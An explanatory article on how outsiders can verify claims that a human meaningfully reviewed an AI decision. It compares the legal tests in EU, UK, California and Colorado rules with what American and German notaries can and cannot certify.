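# How to Verify That a Human Reviewed an AI Decision: Lessons from Notarial Law

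## Why a claim of human review is hard to check

Human review of an AI decision is a check by a person on an AI system's output, before or after that output takes effect. Organisations use such systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment or cover for medical treatment. Lawmakers in the United Kingdom, the European Union and several US states have responded by attaching legal consequences to whether a person took a real part in the decision. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, counts human review of refusals among the common state safeguards in American health insurance. Texas passed a law in 2025 against refusals without human oversight, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. Any such rule creates a practical problem, because somebody has to establish afterwards that the review took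 place.

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to sort claims. A customer claims for six weeks of physiotherapy after a knee operation, and the system recommends refusing the treatment as not medically necessary. The recommendation appears on an employee's screen, and she clicks "approve", which confirms the refusal. The insurer then writes to the customer, refusing the claim and stating that a person reviewed the decision. The insurer here is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions about people, and the employee is the reviewer.

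This case is invented, but at least one real dispute resembles it. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), a federal judge in Sacramento allowed part of a lawsuit against Cigna to proceed. The customers who sued allege that Cigna refused claims by algorithm while its doctors never looked at the files. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that the system, PxDx, is an "algorithm". The suit was still open in August 2026, when the lawyers filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

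### Four things the letter could mean

In the insurer's case, "a person reviewed it" could mean any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Meaning | What the employee did | Trace outside her head |
|---|---|---|
| A person was present | Logged in and clicked "approve" | A user name and a time in the software's log |
| She opened the file | Called up the claim and the surgeon's notes | A log entry showing which documents were on screen, and for how long |
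| She understood it | Grasped what the customer wanted and why the system advised refusal | None, unless somebody asks her to explain |
| She exercised judgement | Considered whether refusal was right, and would have stopped it if not | None, when she agrees with the system |

The customer sees only the letter. A regulator or a court with the power to demand records may be able to check the first two rows, but only if the insurer kept good logs and has not tampered with them. Even a perfect log shows only that a document was on the screen, not that anybody read it.

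The click is weaker evidence of review than it looks. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses the term "gate" for a required sign-off, without which the process produces no decision. The insurer's employee is a gate in this sense, since no refusal goes out until she clicks. But the paper does not count a person as an overseer if they must approve every decision and do so without genuine judgement.

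An outsider also cannot tell from the result whether a reviewer examined the claim. Suppose the insurer's system is right about 97 claims in every 100. A flawless reviewer would change the other three, while one who approved every decision without reading it would change none. Their results would be identical on the remaining 97, so a customer with a single letter has almost no way to tell which reviewer handled the claim. As the system improves, the cases where the two reviewers' results would differ become rarer.

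Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for human oversight, that a reviewer's ability to override the machine is invisible in the output and decays when the system is good. A regulator or client can observe only procedure, meaning that the firm assigned somebody to the task and trained them. Bauer calls procedure a poor proxy. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the argument does not depend on that.

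Some of the vagueness comes from the rules themselves. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz said in KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* that most of the state legislation he has seen would require a human to sign off on any decision the AI proposes. But a sign-off can serve different purposes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine kinds of role a person might play in an algorithmic decision, including correcting errors, carrying accountability, adding friction and being a "warm body". They argue that regulators often insert people "sloppily", in ways that set up both the person and the wider system to fail. Unless someone has specified what the employee is there to do, nobody can check whether she did it.

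### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement that something happened, made so that others can rely on it. The sentence in the insurer's letter loosely resembles an attestation, but it is unsigned. An attestation's value depends on what the signer could have known and how exactly the wording matches that knowledge.

The US Government Publishing Office ends its electronic copy of *Pierce v. Indseth*, an 1883 U.S. Supreme Court judgment, with an attestation that nobody has altered the document since the Office released it. This is a narrow claim that the Office can check, and it does not vouch for the judges' reasoning.

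Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), guidance for state employees who use AI, a reviewer should be able to say honestly "I am responsible for this" before releasing a piece of work, and to accept the blame if it is wrong. This may well make the reviewer more careful, but it gives a stranger little evidence of review. The reviewer accepts responsibility without stating what she read or considered, and the insurer's employee could truthfully say the same after a single click. Oregon does call for more detailed review requirements for uses it has flagged as higher-risk.

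*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states the general rule that a declaration of human oversight does not prove actual oversight. This matters more when the party making the declaration has something to gain. The insurer saves the cost of the physiotherapy if the refusal stands, and its claim of review helps the refusal stand.

### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

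A review can be empty in two ways, which differ in what the reviewer could honestly sign. One is rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without considering whether it is right. Reviewers who rubber-stamp generally know they are doing it, and often their employer has arranged the work so that they can do little else.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, describes two public examples. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under targets that prioritized volume over accuracy. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, an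 algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In both countries, an official could truthfully have said that a person was involved between the algorithm's output and its effect on the citizen.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and it can affect a reviewer who is looking straight at that evidence. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the other forty were wrong. The share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated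 correctly fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was a simulation and wrong unusually often, so these figures do not carry over directly to a clinic. But every reader was present and had the image open, and the experienced ones had shown that they could read mammograms.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT; about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. After statistical adjustment, that group scored about 14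 percentage points lower than doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment that is probably closer to an insurance employee's routine. In it, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, and they corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. The insurer's software recreates that condition if it lets the employee agree with one click but requires a written justification for disagreeing.

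However, people do not always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice from the system significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. So whether the employee clicks to accept a recommendation does not prove whether she considered the claim. Someone who distrusts computers might overturn their recommendations on principle, without considering the claim.

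The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, attributes non-meaningful review to automation bias or to outputs that people cannot interpret. Robodebt and the Polish job centres suggest that the employer's targets and instructions can also be a cause. The cause affects whether requiring a signature would help. An employee who rubber-stamped a refusal would have to lie to sign a statement that she had considered the claim, and fear of the consequences might stop her, but an employee influenced by automation bias would sign in good faith.

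### The notary as a model

A notary is an officer authorised by the state to certify acts such as the signing of a document or the swearing of an oath. The office developed around trade between people who could not check on each other. In Italy in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, notaries drew up nearly every kind of business contract except cash sales, in front of witnesses, and when a notary died, the city collected his registers. According to the National Notary Association, an American professional body, merchants on both sides of the Atlantic centuries later relied on notaries as honest third parties to report damage to ships and cargo.

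In *Pierce v. Indseth*, such a certificate served as proof that a bank had seen a bill of exchange (a written order to pay) and had not paid it. Bankers in Minnesota had drawn the bill on a bank in Norway, which refused to pay the holder, Ole Indseth, in April 1877. A Norwegian notary certified the refusal. When Indseth sued in Minnesota, the bankers objected that nothing showed the certificate to be authentic. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted it on the strength of the notary's seal, because notaries are "officers recognized by the commercial law of the world".

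In *Second National Bank v. Chancellor*, a West Virginia case of 1876, the court explained that common-law principles would normally exclude certificates from foreign officers who act for private parties. To help commerce, the courts deliberately made an exception for unpaid foreign bills, "for public convenience". Strangers could then rely on the office without knowing anything about the person who held it, which carried risks. Thomas Fugill, the first notary in the American colonies, was appointed in New Haven in 1639 and lost the post after he was found to be a forger.

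Notaries now come in two main kinds. The National Notary Association's *Common law versus civil law Notaries* (2011) says that notaries in the common-law tradition, which covers most of the United States, have a strictly limited role of identifying signers, taking their declarations and administering oaths. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the US courts' research agency, they do not draft documents or give legal advice. The civil-law notary of most of continental Europe and Latin America is usually a trained lawyer who drafts the contract, advises both sides and checks that the content is lawful. The *Specific Study of the CEPEJ on the Legal Professions* (2023), from the CNUE, the European association of civil-law notaries, says this notary takes full responsibility for the validity of the whole act, while notaries public can only certify signatures. The CNUE flatters its members,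 but the two kinds of notary do have different duties.

A notary would be useful for AI review because the insurer's customer, like the bankers in Red Wing, has to rely on an account of something they didn't see, and a disinterested witness who could lose a public office would be better evidence than the insurer's own word. The main limit of the analogy is that review is largely a mental act, whereas anyone standing at a bank's counter can see whether it pays a bill or refuses. A notary sitting beside the employee could certify that she opened the file at 10:14 and clicked at 10:19. If she swore that she had weighed the claim properly, the notary could certify that she swore it, but still wouldn't know whether she had.

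Civil-law notaries can partly get around this limit. They must make sure that the parties consent freely and understand how the document will affect them. They assess these states of mind indirectly, by explaining the document and examining what the parties intend. Somebody could similarly question the insurer's employee about the physiotherapy claim. Her answers would be fair evidence that she understood the file, but weaker evidence that she had been ready to disagree with the machine before she was questioned.

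The comparison with notaries remains an analogy. No known law or published proposal would require a notary to certify that a person reviewed an AI decision. The nearest thing is a commercial template, *VRX-1 · Receipt Type 3 · Human Review*, for a "Human Review Receipt" that names the reviewer, the evidence considered, the decision and the reason. Others can detect later changes to the receipt, but whoever creates it also attests to it, with no outside witness. Despite its name, Notary Cloud is a record-keeping service that keeps signed records of AI-assisted decisions. The *AI handbook for European notaries* deals with the AI tools that notaries use in their own offices.

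## What the law means by meaningful human review

Whether the insurer's employee counts in law as having reviewed the physiotherapy claim depends on where the customer lives. Britain's rules on automated decisions apply only if nobody took a meaningful part before the refusal went out. Colorado will give people a right to ask for human review afterwards. When employers rely mainly on a machine's output to dismiss a worker, California will require them to have somebody corroborate that output. Each rule has its own test of what the person must do, and most of the tests combine facts an inspector could check with mental acts nobody can see.

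### Article 22 and the Uber and Ola cases

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

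The article does not define "solely". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the article as a restriction on decisions that lack meaningful human involvement, and European regulators gave it the same reading in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under those guidelines, a token gesture does not count as meaningful involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

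Two Amsterdam courts disagreed about whether Uber's staff had meaningfully reviewed its decisions to close drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them, while Uber answered that people on its risk team had examined the cases. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021, but the Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that Uber had not shown the team's part to be much more than symbolic.

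The case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was simpler. Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings when it classed a ride as invalid. The District Court held in 2021 that these deductions fell under Article 22 because no human was involved in making them.

A company cannot always avoid Article 22 by adding a person at a later stage. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding on loans. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies to SCHUFA when a bank clerk approves or refuses loans simply by following the score.

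Uber also received the heaviest fine under Article 22 so far. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically suspending or closing drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, and for telling drivers too little about it, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, as saying the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human".

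But the case offers little guidance on how much review is enough, because the finding rested on a "complete absence of human intervention", as *Automated decisions* (2026) explains. It was published by CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the investigation. Uber has appealed. A spokesperson told Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the company's policies include human reviews, so the appeal may depend on what its employees did.

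### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has rewritten this part. Under the new Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament put the same definition in the law enforcement rules, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), and both versions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the definition must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

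Parliament left "meaningful" to the regulator. In draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should meet five criteria:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
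- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. The review has to happen before the deployer applies the decision, and the deployer should keep a record of the reviewer's part in it. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

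In one example from the guidance that passes the test, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning. The example doesn't specify how closely the manager looked or what might have led to a different decision. The insurer's employee who only glanced at the surgeon's notes could fit the same description.

The five criteria could still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also due, according to *Automated decision-making* (2026) by the law firm Burges Salmon.

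### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats human oversight mainly as a design requirement. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

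Nearly all of Article 14 concerns what the person overseeing a system could do, so a system could meet it in full even if that person never read a file. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some uses in law enforcement and border control are exempt.

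These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those in recruitment and credit. A system already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

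### California's two rules

California has one rule for businesses' use of personal data and another for employers. The data rule, issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency, covers technology that replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing and employment. The rule does not apply if there is human involvement, which means the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

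The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* contains the agency's replies to objections. Some commenters warned that companies would add a minimum of human involvement to escape the rule, as they said businesses had already done under a New York City law on hiring software. Others asked the agency to require that reviewers have sufficient time and resources. The agency refused, reasoning that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time to it. It also replied that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", since a false claim of human involvement would break the law. That is legally correct, but it does not explain how anyone would discover that the claim was false.

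The employment rule is SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. The final text is reproduced in *SB 947* (2026), from the legislative tracking site GovBuddy. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

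The corroboration can be weak. The employer may use personnel files, work product or interviews with witnesses, but may also use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer for slow work because a faulty scanner missed half her parcels. A manager who checks the recommendation only against the scanner's records will find that they match and won't discover the error.

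The worker must then receive a separate written notice stating that "a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system). Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring an attestation of human review. But the notice does not have to carry a signature, name the reviewer, or describe the evidence. It must give a contact for questions, who need not be the reviewer.

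SB 947 puts the burden of proof on the employer once someone has shown that it used an automated system to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the duties of corroboration and notice. This is sensible because the employer holds nearly all the evidence. However, a dismissed worker cannot sue under the law. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may or may not be enough to make the notices truthful.

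### Colorado's definition

The most demanding definition is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It defines meaningful human review as review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must have training for the task and enough information to understand the system's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output".

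In the physiotherapy case, the primary evidence would be the surgeon's notes, not the system's summary of them. The requirement not to default to the system's output is harder to apply, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system will also agree with it nearly every time.

A person has a right to this review only after a bad outcome, only if they ask for it, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Except in employment matters, the act also exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, from most of its provisions. So the insurer's customer would probably have no right to a review under this act, though a rejected applicant for a job at the same insurer might.

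Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated or cannot be corrected. The compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. For at least three years, deployers must keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance.

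The Colorado Department of Law (the attorney general's office) published its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* in August 2026. The draft requires a notice of a bad outcome to describe accurately the part any human reviewers played. One sample notice, for a student who received only half a scholarship, includes the words "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". As with California's notice, the student would have to take this on trust. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that the draft also covers who is qualified to conduct a review and which records would prove that it happened.

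Comments on the August draft were due by 26 October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The final wording may differ from the draft.

In early December 2026, four of the six rules did not yet apply.

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
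| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | 5 February 2026 | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional (2025 figures) |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | $20,000 per violation |
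| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | $500 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The European and British privacy laws have a general principle of accountability, which requires the deployer to be able to show that it complied. The deployer therefore carries much of the burden of proof, as it does under SB 947.

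### What an outsider can inspect

The tests have different purposes but share most of their elements. An inspector with access to the deployer's premises and records could check some of these elements directly but could only infer the others.

| Element | Where it appears | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | UK draft guidance, California privacy regulations, Colorado, EU AI Act | Job descriptions, software permissions, past changes |
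| Training or competence | UK draft guidance, California privacy regulations, Colorado, EU AI Act | Course records, qualifications, test results |
| Access to the evidence | Colorado explicitly; UK draft guidance and California privacy regulations by implication | Which documents the reviewer could open |
| Timing | Before the decision applies in the UK draft guidance; after a request in Colorado | Times in the software's log |
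| Review of every case | UK draft guidance | Number of decisions against number of logged reviews |
| Consideration of the evidence | UK draft guidance, California privacy regulations, Colorado | Nothing directly |
| Not deferring to the machine | Colorado explicitly; UK draft guidance by excluding token involvement | Nothing directly |

Even the elements that leave evidence need careful checking. In the Polish job centres, a job description would have shown that the advisers had authority but not that their managers had told them not to use it, so an inspector would also need to interview the advisers or look for changes they had made. A training certificate shows only that somebody took a course, as the doctors in the Pakistani trial had.

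Inspection is much better at disproving review than at proving it. If the insurer's employee had no permission to reverse a refusal, or could not open the surgeon's notes, then no meaningful review took place, even if the letter said one had. But even with the permission, training, notes and time, she could still have clicked "approve" without thinking about the claim. An inspector can check that she had these things, but they show only that review was possible. To have reviewed the claim, she must have considered it and not simply deferred to the AI. For that, the inspector has to rely on her word or on indirect evidence, such as how she handles cases with known mistakes.

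### The advantage of claiming review

A deployer has an incentive to resolve this uncertainty by treating its human review as meaningful. In the UK, the rules on automated decisions do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement. The deployer then does not have to provide the special safeguards in those rules, which include telling people about the decision, letting them respond to it and contest it, and giving them human intervention if they ask.

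If the health insurer were British, it would gain even more from claiming that a human was involved. Health data is specially protected, and a deployer may base a solely automated decision on it only with the person's explicit consent or under narrow conditions of public interest. Without that claim, the insurer might have to show that one of these conditions applied or stop fully automating its refusals.

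Under California's privacy regulations, a business whose reviewers meet the three-part test also does not have to notify people before using the technology, let them opt out or explain on request how it reached the decision. Under SB 947, an employer does not have to corroborate the AI's output or send the notice if it persuades the labor commissioner that a manager's judgement was the main basis for a dismissal.

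Colorado may create the same incentive. Its act covers a system only if the output "materially influences" the decision, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offers two alternative tests for that phrase. Both would presume influence when the decision-maker saw a score or recommendation about the person and the decision agreed with it. They differ in how a deployer could rebut the presumption.

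One draft test lists evidence that mostly leaves a trace, such as the decision-maker having recorded a judgement before the system's output became available, or never having viewed the output. The alternative test would let the deployer show that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide. The insurer's employee could claim that she did this analysis after seeing the recommendation, and her claim would be very hard to disprove. The first test is clearly better if the aim is a claim that outsiders can check.

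In its *Colorado ADMT Comments*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asks the state to confirm that the act does not cover a decision if a person exercises independent judgement, even if that person frequently agrees with the system. It wants regulators to ask whether the reviewer had the practical ability and authority to override the output, and to accept documented processes and training as evidence. The Chamber is right that frequent agreement does not prove deference. But its proposal would let deployers rely on the elements that are easy to document without showing that the reviewer actually exercised independent judgement, which is the element most in doubt.

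### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 to look at how this works in hiring, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the candidates' scores and selected people by hand. The evidence indicated that in practice they were making solely automated decisions. The employers may well have been sincere, but they benefited from the mistake because it meant they did not have to apply the safeguards.

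In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores. She concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions.

This manager had authority, training and access to the answers, and she acted before the rejections took effect. An inspector who checked only those elements would have approved the whole process. But how carefully she reviewed each candidate depended on the machine's score, so the candidates with the most reason to want a careful review were the least likely to get one. A successful candidate could still honestly report that a person had considered her answers.

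The ICO says that employers must either provide meaningful human involvement for each candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. It found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. Employers elsewhere in Europe may soon have to show the same thing, because the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment decisions for its joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

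## What a notary's certificate says and leaves out

An employer or insurer that has to prove a review happened could ask an independent witness to certify it. Notarial law is a good guide to what that witness could honestly sign, because it specifies the facts a notary must establish before signing each kind of certificate. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts (2018)*, a model law that state-appointed lawyers drafted for US states to adopt, sets out these facts. The Washington State Legislature's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* is one adopted version.

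### Four notarial acts

The model law still covers the certificate of an unpaid bill, which Ole Indseth relied on in Minnesota, but four other notarial acts are more useful for human review.

| Act | What the person does | What the notary must establish | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Declares that she signed the document for the purpose stated in it | Who she is, and that the signature is hers | "This record was acknowledged before me" |
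| Jurat | Swears or affirms that a statement in the document is true | Who she is, and that the signature is hers | "Signed and sworn to (or affirmed) before me" |
| Witnessing a signature | Signs in front of the notary | Who she is | "Signed [or attested] before me" |
| Certifying a copy | Presents the original with the copy | That the copy is complete and accurate | "a true and correct copy" |

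A woman who signed the deed to sell her house at home last night can still acknowledge it before a notary today, because the notary does not have to see her sign. She only has to declare that the signature is hers and that she signed for the purpose stated in the deed. If she were signing for a company, she would also declare that she had the authority to do so. When a notary witnesses a signature, the notary watches her sign, but she declares nothing about the document.

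A jurat adds an oath. If the seller swears in an affidavit that the roof does not leak, the notary checks her identity and signature, as for an acknowledgment, and certifies that she swore to the statement, without checking whether the roof leaks.

Of the four acts, only certifying a copy requires the notary to examine a document's contents, and the notary just checks that they match the original. A notary can therefore correctly certify a copy of a forged will.

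A notary who signs any of these certificates certifies that they have met the model law's requirements on identity, signatures, personal appearance and conflicts of interest, so far as those apply to the act. The requirements do not cover whether the document is true. According to the Uniform Law Commission's comments, a notarial act can be valid even if the document is the product of fraud, though a court can still set the document aside.

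### Appearance, identity and willingness

A person whose statement or signature is being notarized must appear before the notary. Notaries have sometimes skipped this step, as in *Vancura v. Katris*, an Illinois case that the Uniform Law Commission cites. The commission's *Amendments to Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2021) allow the person to appear over live video.

A notary who knows the signer well enough to be reasonably certain of her identity needs no further evidence. Otherwise, the notary can rely on a passport, driver's license or other official identity document, which can have expired up to three years ago under the model law's suggested limit. A credible witness can also swear to the signer's identity. The notary must know that witness or check the witness's passport or license, because the commission did not want a chain of witnesses vouching for witnesses.

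Meeting the signer also gives the notary a chance to notice that she seems confused or frightened. The notary may refuse to act if not satisfied that she is competent, or that she is signing knowingly and voluntarily. But the model law does not require the notary to investigate either question, and the standard certificates mention neither. A reader of the certificate therefore cannot tell whether the notary talked to the signer for ten minutes or only checked her passport.

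The notary may also refuse to notarize for any other lawful reason. A witness to human review of an AI decision would need the same freedom. If the witness had to sign a certificate for every denied claim, the signature would be as meaningless as the click of an employee who has to approve every denial.

### The rule against interested notaries

A notary may not act on a document if the notary or the notary's spouse is a party to it or has a "direct beneficial interest" in it. A notary who takes the acknowledgment on a deed transferring a house to their own spouse breaks this rule, and a court may cancel the notarial act. Few other breaches have that effect, and the act generally remains valid if, for example, the notary forgets to check a passport.

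In its comments, the commission explains that a fee or salary is not a direct beneficial interest, because it comes from the notary's work and not from the document. An employer may pay for an employee to become a notary and then have that employee notarize the employer's documents all day, even if the employee's salary depends on doing so. The commission advises notaries to avoid any situation that would look improper, but does not require them to.

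If lawmakers copied this rule for AI review, the insurer could employ the notary. The notary would have no personal stake in the customer's physiotherapy, but might worry about being fired for refusing too many certificates. A bonus for each denied claim would be a harder case, because the notary would then gain from the denial itself. Unlike the notarial rule, a rule meant to reassure customers should exclude all of the insurer's employees.

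### Reading aloud in Germany

German notaries have much broader duties. The Beurkundungsgesetz, or notarization act, is their main procedural law and governs the deeds that German law requires for transactions such as house sales. According to the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, the law requires a notary in such cases so that the parties get expert advice, the text matches what they want and the wording is clear.

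When a consumer buys a flat from a developer, the notary must normally supply the draft contract two weeks before the meeting and must document any shorter period in the deed, according to *Gesetz zur Stärkung des Verbraucherschutzes im notariellen Beurkundungsverfahren* in the notaries' journal DNotZ (2013). At the meeting, the notary or somebody else in the notary's presence reads the whole deed aloud. The parties then approve and sign it.

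The German government's bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer elektronischen Präsenzbeurkundung* (Bundesregierung, 2025) reworded the reading rule to refer to the deed's content rather than the deed itself. According to the federal chamber of notaries' *Elektronische Präsenzbeurkundung (ePb)* (Bundesnotarkammer, 2025), the change took effect on 29 December 2025 and expressly lets notaries read from a screen.

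The deed normally ends with a note that all this happened. In a sample from Deubner Verlag's *Praxis des Notariats* (2019), a handbook on notarial practice, the note records that the parties heard the text in German in the notary's presence and then in Italian from an interpreter. An American certificate has no such note, because an American notary does not have to make sure that anyone has read the document.

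Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considers reading the contract aloud the core of notarization, even though it is tedious when the contract is long. In *Dienstpflichtverletzungen eines Notars* (2021), the court explained that the reading confirms that the parties want the contract as it stands, makes them take in its contents and gives the notary another chance to find mistakes. If nobody reads the contract aloud, the notarization is void.

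In that case, the state wanted to remove a Bavarian notary from office, partly because 29 of his deeds appeared to contain passages he should have crossed out, such as a spouse's consent that did not apply. It argued that he could not have read these deeds properly. The court agreed in principle that glaring typing errors, gaps and leftover alternatives suggest that nobody read a deed aloud.

But the state could not prove the charge. The notary admitted that in three deeds he had skipped a consent clause that did not apply and then forgotten to cross it out. The finished deeds gave the false impression that the parties had heard and approved the clause, but the court classed this as a careless failure to correct the text. He insisted that he had read ten other deeds in full, and the state named no witnesses who might have contradicted him. The court thought he could easily have read the alleged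 mistakes aloud under time pressure without noticing them, which would defeat the purpose of the rule but still count as a reading.

The notary kept his office but received a €50,000 fine and a reprimand for all his breaches together, most of which had nothing to do with reading aloud. For AI review, the court's reasoning matters more than the penalty. The insurer's employee could likewise read every page of the surgeon's notes and miss the sentence that contradicts the system's recommendation, and a certificate that she read the notes would still be true.

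### What a German notary can prove about someone's mind

In an earlier case, BGH (2001), a notary certified understanding directly and was wrong. In 1995 a Moroccan couple went to him to authorise a company to buy a flat for them. The deed stated that both knew enough German to follow the proceedings, and that he had satisfied himself of this. He had asked the wife whether she understood German, and she nodded. When he asked whether she knew why she was there, she answered in Arabic and her husband translated. At a second appointment two months later, the notary accepted a single "ja", although she could not follow either deed.

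Prosecutors charged the notary with false certification, but the court upheld his acquittal on that charge. It distinguished facts a notary perceives, such as a person's arrival, from the notary's opinion of that person's language skills. His statement about the woman's German proved only that he believed it. Others could treat his belief as a sign that she understood, but not as full proof.

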